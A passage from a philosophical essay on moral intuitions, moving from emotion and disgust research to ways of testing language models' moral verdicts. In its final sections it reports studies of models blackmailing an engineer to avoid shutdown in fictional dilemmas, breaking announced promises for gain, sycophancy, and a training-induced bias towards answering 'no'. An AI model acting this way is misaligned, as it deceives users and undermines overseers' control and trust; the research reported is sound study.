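Hutton therefore recommends looking for warning signs, such as embarrassment at one's own anger, a feeling of doubt, an unexplained bad mood, a conflict with other beliefs, or a friend's surprise. He imagines Amina, who has 1,000 ethical emotions, of which 800 are fitting and 200 are misplaced. She is embarrassed by 160 of the misplaced ones and, mistakenly, by 40 of the fitting ones. If she ignores every emotion that embarrasses her, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so 95% are true. If she also ignores emotions that come with doubt, and her doubts are about as accurate as her embarrassment but catch some different mistakes, she forms 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so nearly 99% are true.

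The method works only if embarrassment tends to accompany misplaced emotions. In Twain's novel, Huck is ashamed of helping Jim because he has grown up believing that it is theft. Suppose a woman like him had 800 fitting emotions and 200 misplaced ones, and were embarrassed by 80% of the fitting ones and only 20% of the misplaced ones. If she ignored the emotions that embarrassed her, she would form 160 true beliefs and 160 false ones. She would have done better to trust every emotion. Hutton accepts that his method cannot help people whose emotions are thoroughly bad, but Huck's sympathy is good, and the problem is his shame about acting on it.

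Kauppinen relies on Hume's "common point of view". A person takes it up by getting the facts right, imagining everyone's position, and setting aside their own interests, mood and closeness to those involved. He adds that anyone who succeeds will agree with their peers, since people can by definition share this point of view. But a slave-owner may sincerely believe he has taken it up.

### Anger at an insult and sympathy for a beggar

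Suppose a man is furious because a colleague corrected his figures in front of a client. He can ask whether he would be angry if the colleague had corrected somebody else in the same way, and whether he would expect the client to be angry for him. If not, he has hurt feelings rather than a moral intuition. If the colleague lied about the figures to humiliate him, his anger may well fit what happened.

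A gentleman who wants to fight a duel over an insult is a harder case, since he expects every man of honour to share his anger. His anger may even be fitting, because the remark may have been a real offence. But a fitting emotion can still prompt a wrong action, so his anger is no evidence that he may shoot the person who insulted him.

Something similar is true of sympathy for one visible victim. When Kauppinen sees the beggar, his sympathy fits, since the man really is cold and poor. But it does not follow that Kauppinen ought to give the man the money. Other people may need it more, and he feels nothing for them because he cannot see them. From the common point of view, the beggar's nearness should make no difference. Sympathy can make a person aware that someone's suffering counts, but not of how much it counts compared with suffering they cannot see. It is therefore better evidence for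 one of Ross's prima facie duties than for a verdict about what to do.

### Does irrelevant disgust change moral judgments?

Disgust is harder to trust than anger, because faeces, insects and rotting flesh can cause it when nobody has done anything wrong. Some psychologists think it evolved from the reflex of spitting out bitter poisons, and others think it evolved to protect people from disease. On the second theory, people may condemn a harmless act because it reminds them of something contaminating. Kauppinen allows that a tinge of disgust may be part of the intuition that someone has acted depravedly, but disgust alone does not show that they have.

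Psychologists have also tested whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people's moral judgments harsher. In the earliest published experiment, researchers hypnotised participants to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Later researchers induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk or a revolting film scene.

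Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, many of them unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured positive results. Correcting the published figure for this bias reduced it to −0.01, which is practically zero.

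Disgusting tastes and smells appeared to have the strongest effect on moral judgment. In a 2011 experiment, 57 people drank a bitter herbal liquid, fruit punch or water, then rated how wrong six acts were, including shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. The bitter drink made ratings harsher by more than one standard deviation. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people and found little or no support for the original result. In one analysis, people who drank the bitter liquid gave harsher ratings than those who drank water, but not harsher than those who drank punch.

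A nasty taste does not seem to produce moral verdicts, which should reassure intuitionists. The failed replications remove some of the evidence for Haidt's view that feelings cause moral judgments. They matter less to Kauppinen and Hutton, whose claims are about emotions directed at the act itself, such as disgust at shoplifting, and not about unrelated feelings such as a bitter taste.

Even disgust at an act may influence people's moral verdicts less than their beliefs about harm do. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which participants read about someone who had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their feelings of disgust and sympathy did.

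People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so proneness to disgust accounts for about 5% of the variation in harshness. But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies suggesting that disgust is not special. Proneness to many other feelings also predicted people's moral judgments, and proneness to disgust predicted judgments that had nothing to do with morality. Some people may just react strongly to most things. If they know this about themselves, they have a reason to discount the severity of their moral judgments, though not necessarily the judgments themselves.

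## Which tests can be run on a machine's moral answers?

Psychologists cannot have the same person judge a case twice with a fresh mind, so they compare groups of people who read the cases in different orders. But they can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, the same question as often as they like.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asked whether a bystander may push the man off the footbridge, the model might give "no" a probability of 80% and "yes" 20%, and a single draw then determines its answer. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous amount of text and then, in a stage called fine-tuning, on the sort of answers that developers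 want from a chatbot. If a researcher starts a new conversation for each question, earlier answers cannot influence later ones, whereas Koriat and Adiv's students may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

Sidgwick required clarity, reflection and consistency, Audi required firmness, and Bealer required that an intuition seem necessary. Researchers can test a model for something like each of these using only its answers.

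### A bias towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, 285 Americans and the models considered 22 dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. A second study, with 474 people, found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the question was reversed.

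A third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" both when asked about leaving the call to help and when asked about staying on it. Reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

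The fourth study looked for the cause of the two biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned showed neither bias, while the chatbot version showed both strongly. The training meant to make the model a well-behaved chatbot therefore seems to have caused them.

### Clarity

A question about what someone "should" do may be about what is morally permitted, morally required or wise. To test clarity, a researcher asks the question in ordinary words, then asks it again with a precise word in place of the vague one.

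Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, sent the switch case 1,000 times each to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, asking whether "I" should pull the lever. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and mostly avoided the question otherwise. The o1-mini model, which reasons at length before answering, said "yes" 99.2% of the time. This suggested that better reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

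In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and several wordings. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, all four models converged on the utilitarian answer, whether or not they reasoned first. He concluded that GPT-4o's low rate of approval came from safety training triggered by a request for advice, not from a rule against killing. The footbridge results replicated better, since models that reasoned tended to approve of pushing the man more often, though they also often rejected pushing him or refused to answer.

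A change of this kind need not be a contradiction, because the bystander may be permitted to pull the lever without being obliged to. It shows that the model first answered a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. If a verdict stays the same after clarification, it is at least a verdict on a definite claim. But a model can define a term correctly and then fail to apply it, so it helps to follow the definition with a case that it settles.

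### Consistency

Simple rewording now makes little difference to models' moral answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings at least nine times out of ten. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of the answers, not reliably more than the 3% that changed when the same question was repeated. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and also found no reliable change in four models' answers.

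*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. Changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question did. Describing the same conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, altered 22.8%.

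Reversing a yes/no question is a harder test to design. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 dilemmas written in pairs. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version the friend will do it only if you ask, and in the second the friend will do it unless you object. Someone who answers "no" to intervening both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in 17.9% of pairs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 11.9%. Grok also answered "yes" to both in 14.7%. The researchers chose these dilemmas to be difficult, and on a random selection from a larger set, Claude answered "no" to both versions in 8.3% of pairs.

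Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as a bias, but a deontologist could consistently think that she should not have the deer killed and need not stop someone else from killing it. It is better to ask whether the model approves of an act and then whether it opposes the same act, although someone undecided could still answer "no" to both.

A model may favour "yes" because of the word itself, because that option comes first, or because "yes" affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately across 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million questions, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no effect.

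Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, scored −0.91 on the ordinary test, so it almost always answered "no". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this score and the order of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 and looked nearly unbiased. But when Huang labelled the options "A" and "B" and kept changing which letter meant what, the model favoured the option that affirmed the question by +0.42. It tended to approve of an act when asked whether it approved, and to oppose the same act when asked whether it opposed it. So the bias has persisted since the work by Cheung and colleagues, but it has become harder to detect in some newer models.

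Earlier models were sensitive to even smaller changes. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer.

Much of this instability may come from the answer format. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, they clearly chose one course of action in 97.5% of their answers. Two other models classified these answers and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also correlated with the tested models' ratings of each option, typically at 0.87. A researcher should therefore ask a model for its decision in its own words before concluding that it contradicts itself. If the verdict still changes with the wording or order, it is as suspect as a person's verdict that depends on which story came first.

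### Firmness

The simplest test of firmness is to ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of the disputes, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Rewording was most likely to change a model's verdict on the disputes where its repeated answers varied. This matches Koriat's finding about answers that people feel unsure of.

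The next step is to object to the machine's answer. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine mostly older models that experts or most people favoured the other answer, without giving a reason. On moral questions, the models changed 37% of the answers that agreed with the researchers' answer key and 37% of those that did not. On factual questions, they gave up 40% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan infer that, in ethics, the models did not distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure.

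The answer key makes this doubtful. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the key on 50.3% of the moral questions, about what chance would give, so the key is a poor guide to which changes were improvements. The experiment does show that a bare appeal to experts or the majority can change many moral answers. Among answers that had agreed with the key, the share that changed ranged from 10% for the largest Llama model to 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

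Moral answers also seem easier to change than mathematical ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but mistaken arguments, and found that the models abandoned those answers more often in moral disputes than in mathematics. A model may also soften its verdict without reversing it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models condemned an action less readily when replying to the person who did it than when assessing it independently.

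Audi expects people to give up an intuition when they have weighty reasons, so a model that resisted every objection would not pass. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different rating. When that rating was one or two points from their own, the models typically moved 30–50% of the way towards it. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7–24% of the way. The difference remained when Wang and Koch allowed for how persuasive the arguments were.

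This suggests that the models were responding partly to how much the argument differed from their first answer, and not only to its merits. People do this too, but it is not the firmness Audi wanted. A better test would compare an empty objection with a good one. A model should keep its verdict when told only "I disagree", but change it when given a fact that removes the reason for it.

### Reflection

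Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this on or off. Madur compared the verdicts of the same five models on 100 scenarios in both settings. Reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the moral theory that a model gave as the basis for its verdict, in 9–19% of scenarios.

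Claude used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen used 2,639, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable partly because it hardly reasoned. Reasoning had a larger effect on the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without it. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. The evidence for this increase is fairly weak, and the models may agree more only because they have learned the same arguments.

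A model's answers also depend on how it is told to reason. Lee and colleagues tested eight models, which answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma 30% of the time when they answered directly. This rate fell to 14% when the models reasoned step by step, and to 21% when they first stated a general principle and then applied it. It rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then made the best case against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that commit to an answer early may use the remaining text to justify it, as Haidt thinks people often do. The two instructions that lowered the rate also made the models answer "yes" to both versions more often, so they did not simply remove the bias.

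Huang found that reasoning removed some effects but not others. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest amount of reasoning nearly eliminated the influence of option order, but the model still favoured one of the two words. A verdict that survives written reasoning is at least more than the model's first response. This is more reassuring if the reasoning considered a point against the verdict.

### Necessity

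Asking a model whether a moral principle is necessarily true reveals little, because its training text probably includes what philosophers have written on the subject. A more useful test is to invent cases and check whether the model applies the principle the same way whenever the relevant features are the same.

Madur wrote ten cases in three versions each, changing details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts in one case, GPT-5.5 in two and DeepSeek-V3.1 in three. With reasoning, each was inconsistent in only one. Some of these details, such as age or a criminal record, might be morally relevant in certain cases, so researchers have to decide in advance which changes should make no difference. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty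 by putting an unrelated passage before each dilemma.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weigh principles against each other consistently. They asked GPT-5.2 and four other models to choose the worse of two wrongs, such as injuring someone or being disloyal, for every pairing of seven kinds of wrong. If a model ranks the seven, its choices should be transitive, like the relation "better than" in Huemer's formal intuitions. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, covering six sets of examples with the two wrongs in both orders. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking if the model had to follow it at least half the time, but only eight did if it had to follow it 90% of the time.

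Mentioning the two wrongs in the opposite order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, it moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in half of its comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five had a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, which made their views look settled.

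Wasson and colleagues measured the first token of each answer, before any reasoning, so the models might do better with time to reason. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that models show substantial moral knowledge under better conditions, and that even some smaller models can weigh considerations well. But applying a principle evenly shows only that a model's verdicts follow the features the principle mentions, and a model that applied the rules of a caste system to every invented case would also pass.

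### One principle through all five tests

Suppose a researcher wants to test how a model treats Ross's principle that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. She uses the example of the woman who has promised to lend her brother £10,000 for his café.

To test for clarity, she asks whether people ought to keep their promises. If the answer is "yes", she asks whether a promise always counts as a reason, and then whether anyone may ever break one. Ross would answer "yes" to both. Wang and Koch's example question, whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, doesn't show whether the model accepts the principle, because Ross thought other reasons can outweigh a promise.

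To test consistency, the researcher asks whether the promise gives the woman a reason to lend the money. In a new conversation, she asks whether the promise makes no difference to what the woman has reason to do. The answers should be "yes" and "no", respectively. The researcher then changes the order and labels of the options, retells the story from the brother's point of view, and asks for a decision in plain words.

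To test firmness, she repeats the question in 100 new conversations. In some she replies that she disagrees, and in others she claims, without argument, that most philosophers reject the principle. Neither reply should change the verdict. In a third group she adds that the brother has told his sister she need not lend the money. This should change the verdict, because he has released her from the promise.

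An intuitionist can test the effect of reflection by comparing a machine's answers with and without written reasoning. She might include Ross's case in which breaking a promise does slightly more good than keeping it, since it is easy to add up the benefits and forget the promise. If the verdict changes, she checks whether the reasoning contains an argument against the principle of keeping promises or only leaves the promise out.

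To test for necessity, an intuitionist needs unfamiliar cases, because the model has probably been trained on discussions of Ross's two dying men. She could describe settlers on another planet who make promises by exchanging coloured stones. Changing the settlers' names or the colour of the stones should not affect the model's verdict, but the verdict may well change if one settler hands over a stone at gunpoint.

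A model that passed all five tests might still break its own promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break promises they have announced publicly when they gain by it, mostly without any sign of deliberate deception. This is a reason not to predict a model's conduct from its verdicts. It does not show that the model's verdicts about promises are wrong, since people also break promises they think they ought to keep.

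### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Contradictory verdicts cannot all be right, but a model's consistent verdicts, like a slave-owner's, can all be wrong.

Training can also produce consistency without better judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet had a small version of Google's Gemma 4 write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and choose the better one in each pair. They then trained the model to write more arguments like the winners. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% after.

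The model's judgment did not improve in other respects. When it was given each side of a dispute in turn, it still agreed with both sides 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Including four well-chosen examples in the question also made the untrained model more consistent, reducing the changes due to order to 2.1%.

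Suppose, to use invented figures, that verdicts based on a principle pass a consistency test 95% of the time and verdicts based on superficial cues pass it 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a verdict is based on a principle by 95/60, or about 1.6, while a failure divides them by eight.

If developers train a model until even its superficial verdicts pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds by only about 6%, and a failure divides them by two instead of eight. Researchers therefore learn more from new tests than from tests that developers have used in training.

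## Can a machine's understanding, inner states and sources be checked?

Some of the intuitionists' conditions concern more than a person's answers. A model could answer consistently and firmly without understanding its answers and without anything seeming true to it. It might also have inferred its answers, or taken them from the same source as other models.

### Understanding

In 2026 Haas and colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether language models are competent in ethics. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains the plan with help from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. A system shows moral performance if its answers are morally appropriate, and moral competence if it gives those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

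Familiar cases can't separate understanding from imitation. Models learn from text that includes the surgeon case and decades of commentary on it, so a model may reject cutting up the young man only because most of the commentary does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem". Haas and colleagues want new cases, written so that a model cannot succeed by guessing what people want to hear. They would also vary the details to see whether the model responds to the ones that matter. Lying to one's husband may be acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

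Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, objected that earlier tests usually pointed out which features of a case mattered. They scored models on five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, saying what reasons those features give, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. On the usual kind of case, models did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people. Some of the models' earlier success therefore probably came from how the cases were written.

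A more exact test comes from the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which Semler (2025) applies to machines in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Suppose the woman who promised her brother £10,000 need not lend it, because he has released her. Someone who understands why can follow this explanation and restate it in their own words. Told of the release, they can work out that she need not lend the money, and told that she need not lend it, they can recognise the release as the reason. They can also draw the conclusion and identify the reason in a similar case, for instance if he says only that he has given up on the café. Recited commentary might be enough for the original case, so new cases are more revealing.

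If a model picked out the right features in every new case, it is hard to say what understanding would add, even if the model passed by noticing resemblances to cases in its training text, as a sceptic may suggest. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, similarly defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them.

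On Audi's original account of self-evidence, a machine that understood promises would be justified in believing Ross's principle, provided it could have beliefs at all. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

### Does anything seem true to a model?

Huemer's definition requires a seeming as well as understanding. Asking a model whether breaking a promise seems wrong to it gives only weak evidence of anything inside the model. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that people have got models to report that they are conscious and, with little effort, to report the opposite. Models also learn from text in which people describe their own minds, which further weakens the evidence.

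Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared a model's reports with its internal states. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, recorded the activations for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary passage. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might insert "thoughts" into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting.

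Across many concepts, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. When Lindsey inserted nothing, the models did not report an inserted thought in any of 100 trials. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and the results do not show that the models are conscious.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two other models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Depending on where in the network they inserted the concept, Qwen reported an insertion in 4–54% of its coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect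 that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

This is not enough for reporting an intuition, which is always the seeming truth of a particular claim. Someone who knew only that a thought had occurred to her would not know what it was about. Researchers could adapt Lindsey's method by finding the internal state that accompanies a model's condemnation of an act, weakening it, and checking whether the model stops reporting that the act seems wrong. If it did, that would show that the report depends on the state, but not that the state is a seeming.

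Whether a machine's reaction could be a genuine moral intuition depends partly on whether seemings require consciousness. Smithies, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, argues that perception can justify beliefs only because it is conscious. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. Smithies thinks they have no more justification for believing that there is an X than they would have for a blind guess.

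Smithies then imagines a patient who forms such beliefs spontaneously and confidently, and another who can also tell what visual information his brain is using. He thinks neither is better justified, because another reliable habit doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the same is true of intuition, a model without consciousness could answer every moral question correctly and have no intuitions, much like Bealer's imagined creature, whose guesses about mathematics are correct because of telepathy it doesn't notice.

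The opposing view defines a seeming by the role it plays, perhaps as any state that inclines its owner to accept a claim, does not come from inference, and can persist when the owner rejects the claim. Semler defends a view of this kind about moral agency and holds that people can have intuitions without the feelings that often accompany them. This is plausible, since few people feel anything about whether "better than" is transitive. But Smithies could accept this and say that there is still something it is like for the claim to strike a person as true.

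Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a language model is conscious. So if seemings require consciousness, researchers can't yet check whether a model has seemings. They could look for a state with the right role, if that is all a seeming requires.

The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a model's verdicts. Smithies allows that a blindsight patient is justified in trusting his guesses about what is on a screen once he learns that they are usually right. A user could trust a machine for the same reason. But anybody can check the patient's guesses by looking at the screen, while a user has to check a machine's moral verdicts against their own moral judgments.

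### Emotion

If some moral intuitions are emotions, as Kauppinen thinks, a machine without emotions would lack those intuitions. Semler discusses a related argument by Rodogno, who compares "wrong" with "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies colours by touch could tell which things are red, but Rodogno thinks she would miss part of the concept, such as how colours are connected with moods. He thinks people likewise grasp part of what "wrong" means only through moral emotions. Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people and why. People also think about other people's pain without feeling it.

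This reply shows that a machine might use the word "wrong" correctly without having emotions. It is less clear that the machine could discover for itself that something is wrong. A model might be like Hutton's Barney, who was unmoved by the drama about slavery that changed Fred's mind. But Barney can listen to Fred, and models learn from a great deal of text by people like Fred.

A model's own descriptions of its feelings don't settle whether it has any. Some of the models Lindsey tested described emotional reactions to an inserted concept, but the experiment could not confirm those reactions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on about 12,000 stories that narrate how an AI character handles its emotions in difficult conversations. A model trained this way might well describe feelings whether or not it felt anything.

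### Inference and theory

Audi's requirement that an intuition not depend on a theory looks hard for a model to meet, since models are trained on the writings of Mill, Ross and their critics. A model that condemns the surgeon without writing out any reasoning may resemble the utilitarian who has applied her theory for thirty years and no longer notices it.

Researchers could run a test on models that is impossible with people. They could remove moral philosophy from the training text, train a second model on the rest, and see whether it still accepts Ross's principle about promises. If it did, its acceptance would not depend on philosophers' theories and would probably have come from ordinary talk about promises, which is also how children learn about them. Removing every trace of theory would be difficult, because novels, sermons and newspaper columns contain a lot of it. Chalmers suggests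 a similar test for consciousness, which would check whether a model describes features of consciousness after training on nothing related to it.

A model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how it reached a verdict. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 had to say the first word that a sentence brought to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, though the real cause was the insertion.

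Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often invent explanations of their own responses afterwards. So a model may not have inferred its verdict from the argument it writes down, and it may rely on an unstated argument even when it gives only a verdict. Changing a premise to see whether the verdict changes is more informative than relying on what the model writes.

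### Agreement between models

If five models condemn the same act, their agreement may be little better evidence than one model's answer, because companies train their models on overlapping collections of text and use similar methods to turn them into chatbots. A hundred answers from the same model aren't a hundred independent judgments either, though they show how firm its answer is.

The guess "apple" is an example of a shared error outside ethics. It was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama, which come from different companies, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If one wrong guess were picked at random from each model, both would be "apple" about 16% of the time (0.748 × 0.213). A shared mistake can therefore be quite likely with models, whereas one about the number plate in Huemer's detective example was extremely unlikely.

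Models may share moral errors too. If all four of the chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested advised against intervening, their agreement might reflect their bias towards inaction more than the merits of the case.

A model's agreement with a person is also weak evidence, because the model learned from what people wrote. Two models giving the same verdict for the same reasons would be stronger evidence if they had learned from very different texts, perhaps in different languages.

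### Where a model's verdicts come from

A man may never find out that he got his opinion of servants from his father, but a developer can record everything that went into a model, and can also train two copies differently and compare them.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, did this to find out why earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They suspected that later training had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what they had learned from their initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Models behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

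They then trained copies of the same model on different material:

- Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a much larger set of examples close to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

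In a separate experiment, stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The experiments identify causes of a model's conduct much better than anyone can identify the effects of a person's upbringing. The success of the advice conversations also suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts, since it had to apply advice given to other people to its own situation. But Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They also found that a model could give different answers about its own beliefs and about Claude's, so it is harder to tell which answers express what the model accepts.

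Knowing where a verdict came from does not show whether to discount it. If Anthropic had written a different constitution, the same kind of training would presumably have pushed the model towards different verdicts, whether or not they were true. A child's upbringing works the same way. So the model's verdicts are only as trustworthy as the constitution and training text behind them, and people have to assess those by argument. Outsiders usually lack the developers' records, and even with a complete record they could not tell which of its many passages produced a particular verdict.

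Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Oh and Demberg note that when training encourages a model to match users' beliefs, the model may give answers that appeal to raters instead of true ones, a tendency called sycophancy.

Sycophancy resembles self-interest because it can produce a verdict whether or not the verdict is true. But a slave-owner benefits from believing that slavery is acceptable, and it's unclear whether a model benefits from anything. Evolution is a closer comparison, because it favoured tendencies that helped people reproduce, as training favours tendencies that raters approve of. If raters approve of careful and accurate answers, however, training also pushes the model towards the truth.

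Sycophancy is easier to detect than self-interest because it favours whoever is asking, whereas self-interest always favours the same person. A researcher can give a model the same facts about an eviction twice, once as the landlord and once as the tenant, and see whether it sides with both.

### Can a machine be a moral peer?

Many people already rate AI moral advice highly, which might suggest that a model can be an epistemic peer. Scientific American describes a study in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. The researchers wrote that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution because the column's questions are so difficult. Such ratings measure performance,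 and May objects that using the phrase "moral expertise" assumes a competence nobody has yet tested.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a chatbot does not qualify as a partner in moral argument. It applies the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that people who argue about ethics must be able to reflect on their own norms and change them. A chatbot adapts to what the user writes, but without reflecting on its norms in this way. Semler leaves more room for a future machine to qualify, since she argues that a system without consciousness could respond to moral reasons and act on them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, takes a middle position, arguing that AI systems can act much like experts and peers but that philosophers defined those terms with human beings in mind.

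The argument from disagreement applies even to Mark's and Shirley's thermometers, so it does not need a partner of the sort Habermas describes. A model's disagreement could count against a person's intuition in the same way if the model were reliable and reasonably independent. At present, its reliability in ethics is hard to measure, and it is doubtful that it is independent of other models or of the people whose writing it learned from.

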